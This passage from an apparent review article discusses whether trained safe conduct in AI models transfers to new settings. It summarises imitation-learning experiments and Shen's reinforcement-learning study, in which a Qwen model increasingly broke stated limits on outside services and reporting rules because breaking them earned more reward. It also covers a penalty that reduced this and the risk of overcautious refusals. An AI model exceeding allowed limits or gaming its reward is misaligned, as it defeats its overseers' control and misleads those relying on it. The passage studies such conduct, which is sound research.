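Here $a$ and $b$ are two tasks, $f$ gives the right behaviour for each, and the supremum (sup) is in effect the largest value of the ratio over all pairs of tasks. In the drone example the ratio is about 1 without the crowd and at least 50 with it. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of control systems, requiring robustness to disturbances can make the constant arbitrarily larger. Their bound doesn't guarantee an increase in every such system, but the constant increased in all their simulations.

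They also trained learners to imitate teachers that either ignored safety or respected it. The table gives each learner's error, meaning its distance from what its teacher would have done. The drone's errors are on a different scale from the language model's.

| Learner | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
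| | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, learned to manage customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. It copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but it copied the safe teacher much less accurately on new tasks. Not every departure from the safe teacher is dangerous, so the error doesn't measure how often the model did harm. The safe teacher also had the safety rules in its prompt, while the model was given only the task, the web pages and its own earlier commands. The model apparently had to work out the rules from examples, which is harder than applying rules it can read.

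*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports more encouraging results with reinforcement learning. The experiments used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any honest solution. In one kind of task, the model had a limit on its use of outside services and could get more work done by exceeding it. The model broke this rule in 27.1% of attempts before training and in 75.0% after GRPO that rewarded only the work done, although the instructions stated the limit every time.

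Shen then subtracted a penalty of 1 from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point. Such a penalty works only if it exceeds the extra reward from cheating. For example, if the best dishonest attempt earns 0.9 and the best honest one earns 0.6, the penalty must exceed 0.3. With the penalty, violations fell to 8.3%. When the model had a larger allowance, it used it without breaking the rules in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply become overcautious.

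This conduct carried over to new situations. Shen tested the model on 32 tasks in which the evidence required to publish a result changed partway through, which never happened in training. It finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without the penalty. Transfer between less similar tasks was weaker. When the training tasks concerned accurate reporting and the test concerned limited resources, the penalty reduced profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4%. In both comparisons, the model trained without the penalty had been rewarded for cheating. If that training worsened its conduct in the new tasks, the comparisons overstate the improvement over the original model.

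These results mostly don't conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Plaut's 84% shows that caution can survive later training in the same setting, but it is little evidence of whether caution transfers to a new one. Slutzky and colleagues claim only that safe conduct transfers less well than the ability to do the task, not that it never transfers. Shen's results fit that claim, since the model trained with the penalty did all of the required work on the 32 new tasks but did not complete the task safely in about one attempt in nine.

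The evidence on the remedy is more mixed. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, but Shen's model improved on new tasks after such training. This may be because Shen's model could read the rules and learned from the consequences of its own actions, while Slutzky's model copied a teacher. Both models were small, so neither experiment shows what the strongest current models would do.

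### Feedback from each setting, or stated principles

A developer can respond to these gaps by adding feedback from each setting where the model will work. Both Plaut and Shen found large improvements once training included tasks with tools, and Shen's improvements extended to some tasks left out of training. But the developer must build these tasks and find a way to judge the model's work on them. Shen's penalty relied on a program that recorded every violation. Such a program can detect whether an agent exceeded an allowance, but not whether it should have consulted a doctor before changing a prescription. That would require an expert or a judge model, and both have weaknesses in expert fields.

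The alternative is to train the model on written principles, such as "find out what you don't know before doing something you can't undo", and have it work out what they require in each case. One principle could cover the metformin request, a deleted file and a legal filing without separate feedback for each. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) trained models to recall and reason about written safety policies before answering, and reported better conduct on requests unlike those in training. But those requests were conversational, and Anthropic's study is a reason not to assume the same improvement in tasks with tools.

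Shen's experiment also shows that stating a rule is not enough if the reward favours breaking it. The experiment tested rules in a prompt rather than principles learned in training, but a developer who trains a model on principles and then rewards only finished work could face the same problem. A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, one on feedback from several settings and the other on principles, and test both in a setting that neither had seen.

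Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to combine the two. Shen's successful training did this on a small scale by including the rules in the instructions and penalizing the agent for breaking them. A team could write principles for all its settings, collect feedback in a few that are as different as possible, and keep at least one out of training for testing. The team should count needless questions and refusals in that test as well as violations, because an agent could avoid entering a wrong dose by refusing to change any prescription.
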